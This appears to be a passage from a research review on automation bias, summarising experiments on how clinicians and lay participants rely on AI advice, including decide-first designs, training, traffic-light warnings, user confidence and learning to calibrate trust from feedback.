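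Participants spent a little over half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who received it missed it. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the participant. Deciding first may therefore prompt people to examine disagreements, but it gives them little reason to look for a mistake they share with the tool.

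The closest evidence from professionals comes from observations of 12 clinicians. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians who could use a language model freely treated it as a place to look things up, often scanning the answer for one confirming detail. Five of the clinicians instead had to write a note to a specialist and give that note to the model, and they engaged with the answers more critically. Clinicians already write such notes, so this requirement may irritate them less than a 30-second wait, but the study did not measure whether it improved their decisions.

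### Training and warnings

Training is meant to get professionals into the habit of checking AI output without the tool forcing them to. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to half of the physicians.

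Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other cases. Part of that drop comes from the absence of good advice, because the comparison group had correct AI advice and no group worked without AI.

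The trial shows that physicians can still be misled after 20 hours of training, but it can't show whether training helps, because every participant had received it. In Skitka's earlier study, which did make that comparison, students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. Professional experience is not a reliable substitute for training. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviewed, even moderately experienced radiologists correctly rated only 24.8% of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

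In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a two-part warning given at the moment of decision. The first part showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to correct their general expectations. The second gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

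Qazi and colleagues randomised 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without these warnings. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). This trial is the best evidence from professionals that any of these changes improves decisions, although the true gain could be small.

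The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark figure, but the trial tested them only together. A general notice such as the benchmark figure applies equally to right and wrong advice, like the word "Verify" that Skitka added to every instruction without effect. The light differs from case to case, so it can help a physician decide which recommendation to doubt. It is a second opinion from other models, so it would miss errors that all the models share.

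Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which favours any measure that makes people more sceptical. If the warnings had raised scores by 20 points on the wrong recommendations and lowered them by 4.8 points on the right ones, the average gain would have been the 7.6 points seen in the trial. With a tool that is wrong in one case out of ten, the same effects would lower the average score by 2.3 points.

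### The user's own confidence

Users' confidence in their own judgment can limit the effect of a warning or a score. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, studied this with 112 lay participants who guessed whether people earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants answered and rated their confidence, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw the model's confidence, a third saw both plus how often the model was right for each kind of answer, and a fourth saw all of this plus SHAP explanations.

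People reported relying on the model 7.8% less when they felt confident than when they felt unsure, but only 2.4% more when the model was confident than when it was not. These figures come from a questionnaire rather than observed behavior, but the accuracy results fit the same pattern. Participants' accuracy improved most when they were unsure and the model was confident. The model's advice made almost no difference to their accuracy when they were confident and the model was not.

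Adding explanations to the confidence information improved people's understanding of the model but not their decisions. When both the person and the model were confident, accuracy fell slightly, but the fall was statistically significant only in the group that saw explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also showed the AI's confidence beside its explanation whenever the AI was uncertain, and found no significant difference from showing the explanation alone.

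Among professionals, Agarwal's radiologists showed a similar pattern. Their readings improved with AI when they were unsure and got worse when they were confident. A tool could ask the doctor for her first diagnosis and how sure she is of it, then offer advice only when she has doubts. This would interrupt her much less often but would not catch the mistakes she was confident about. None of these experiments tried this approach.

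### Learning from outcomes

If users find out whether the tool was right, they may learn to correct its confidence scores themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 lay participants. On each of 50 trials, participants briefly saw moving dots of different colours, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help them judge.

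| AI's confidence scores | Right in trials 1–10 | Right in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People soon learned to rely less on an overconfident AI or more on an underconfident one. Reversed confidence scores were much harder to learn to use. In the group that saw them, 44% of participants were still right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

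Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple formula:

log-odds that the user thinks the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of the displayed confidence

Here b is the user's general trust in the AI and w is her sensitivity to its scores. A displayed confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the user's belief at that score depends on b alone. In the overconfident condition, b began at 0.62, so people took "50%" to mean about 65%. By the last trial b had fallen to −1.9, and they took the same score to mean about 13%.

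After each outcome, both numbers move in proportion to the user's surprise. For b, the rule is:

new b = old b + learning rate × (outcome − expected accuracy)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The estimated learning rate for the overconfident AI's mistakes is 0.46, so one mistake at a score of 50% would lower b from 0.62 to 0.32, and the user would then read a 50% score as 58%.

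Learning when to trust a tool is much harder in an emergency department than it was in the experiment. A doctor who orders a scan knows within hours whether the patient had a clot, but if she trusts a low score and sends the patient home, she may never hear about a clot the tool missed. She will therefore learn more about false alarms than about misses. A tool that is right 95% of the time also makes only two or three mistakes in 50 cases, whereas the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time. The experimental AI's scores also separated its right answers from its wrong ones so cleanly that an ideal observer could have been correct on 97% of trials.

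None of these experiments followed users through months of work. Li and Steyvers' participants took about nine minutes, and the veterinary radiologists read their 40 images in two sessions. Even in that short time, the annoyance may have grown. On the first five images, the share of cases in which radiologists found the AI useful differed by less than 10 percentage points between the two orders. On the last five, the gap was as large as 30 points, with those who had to decide first finding the AI useful less often. If a hospital required its doctors to decide first, after a few months they might enter any diagnosis just to see the tool's answer, or stop looking at the answer.
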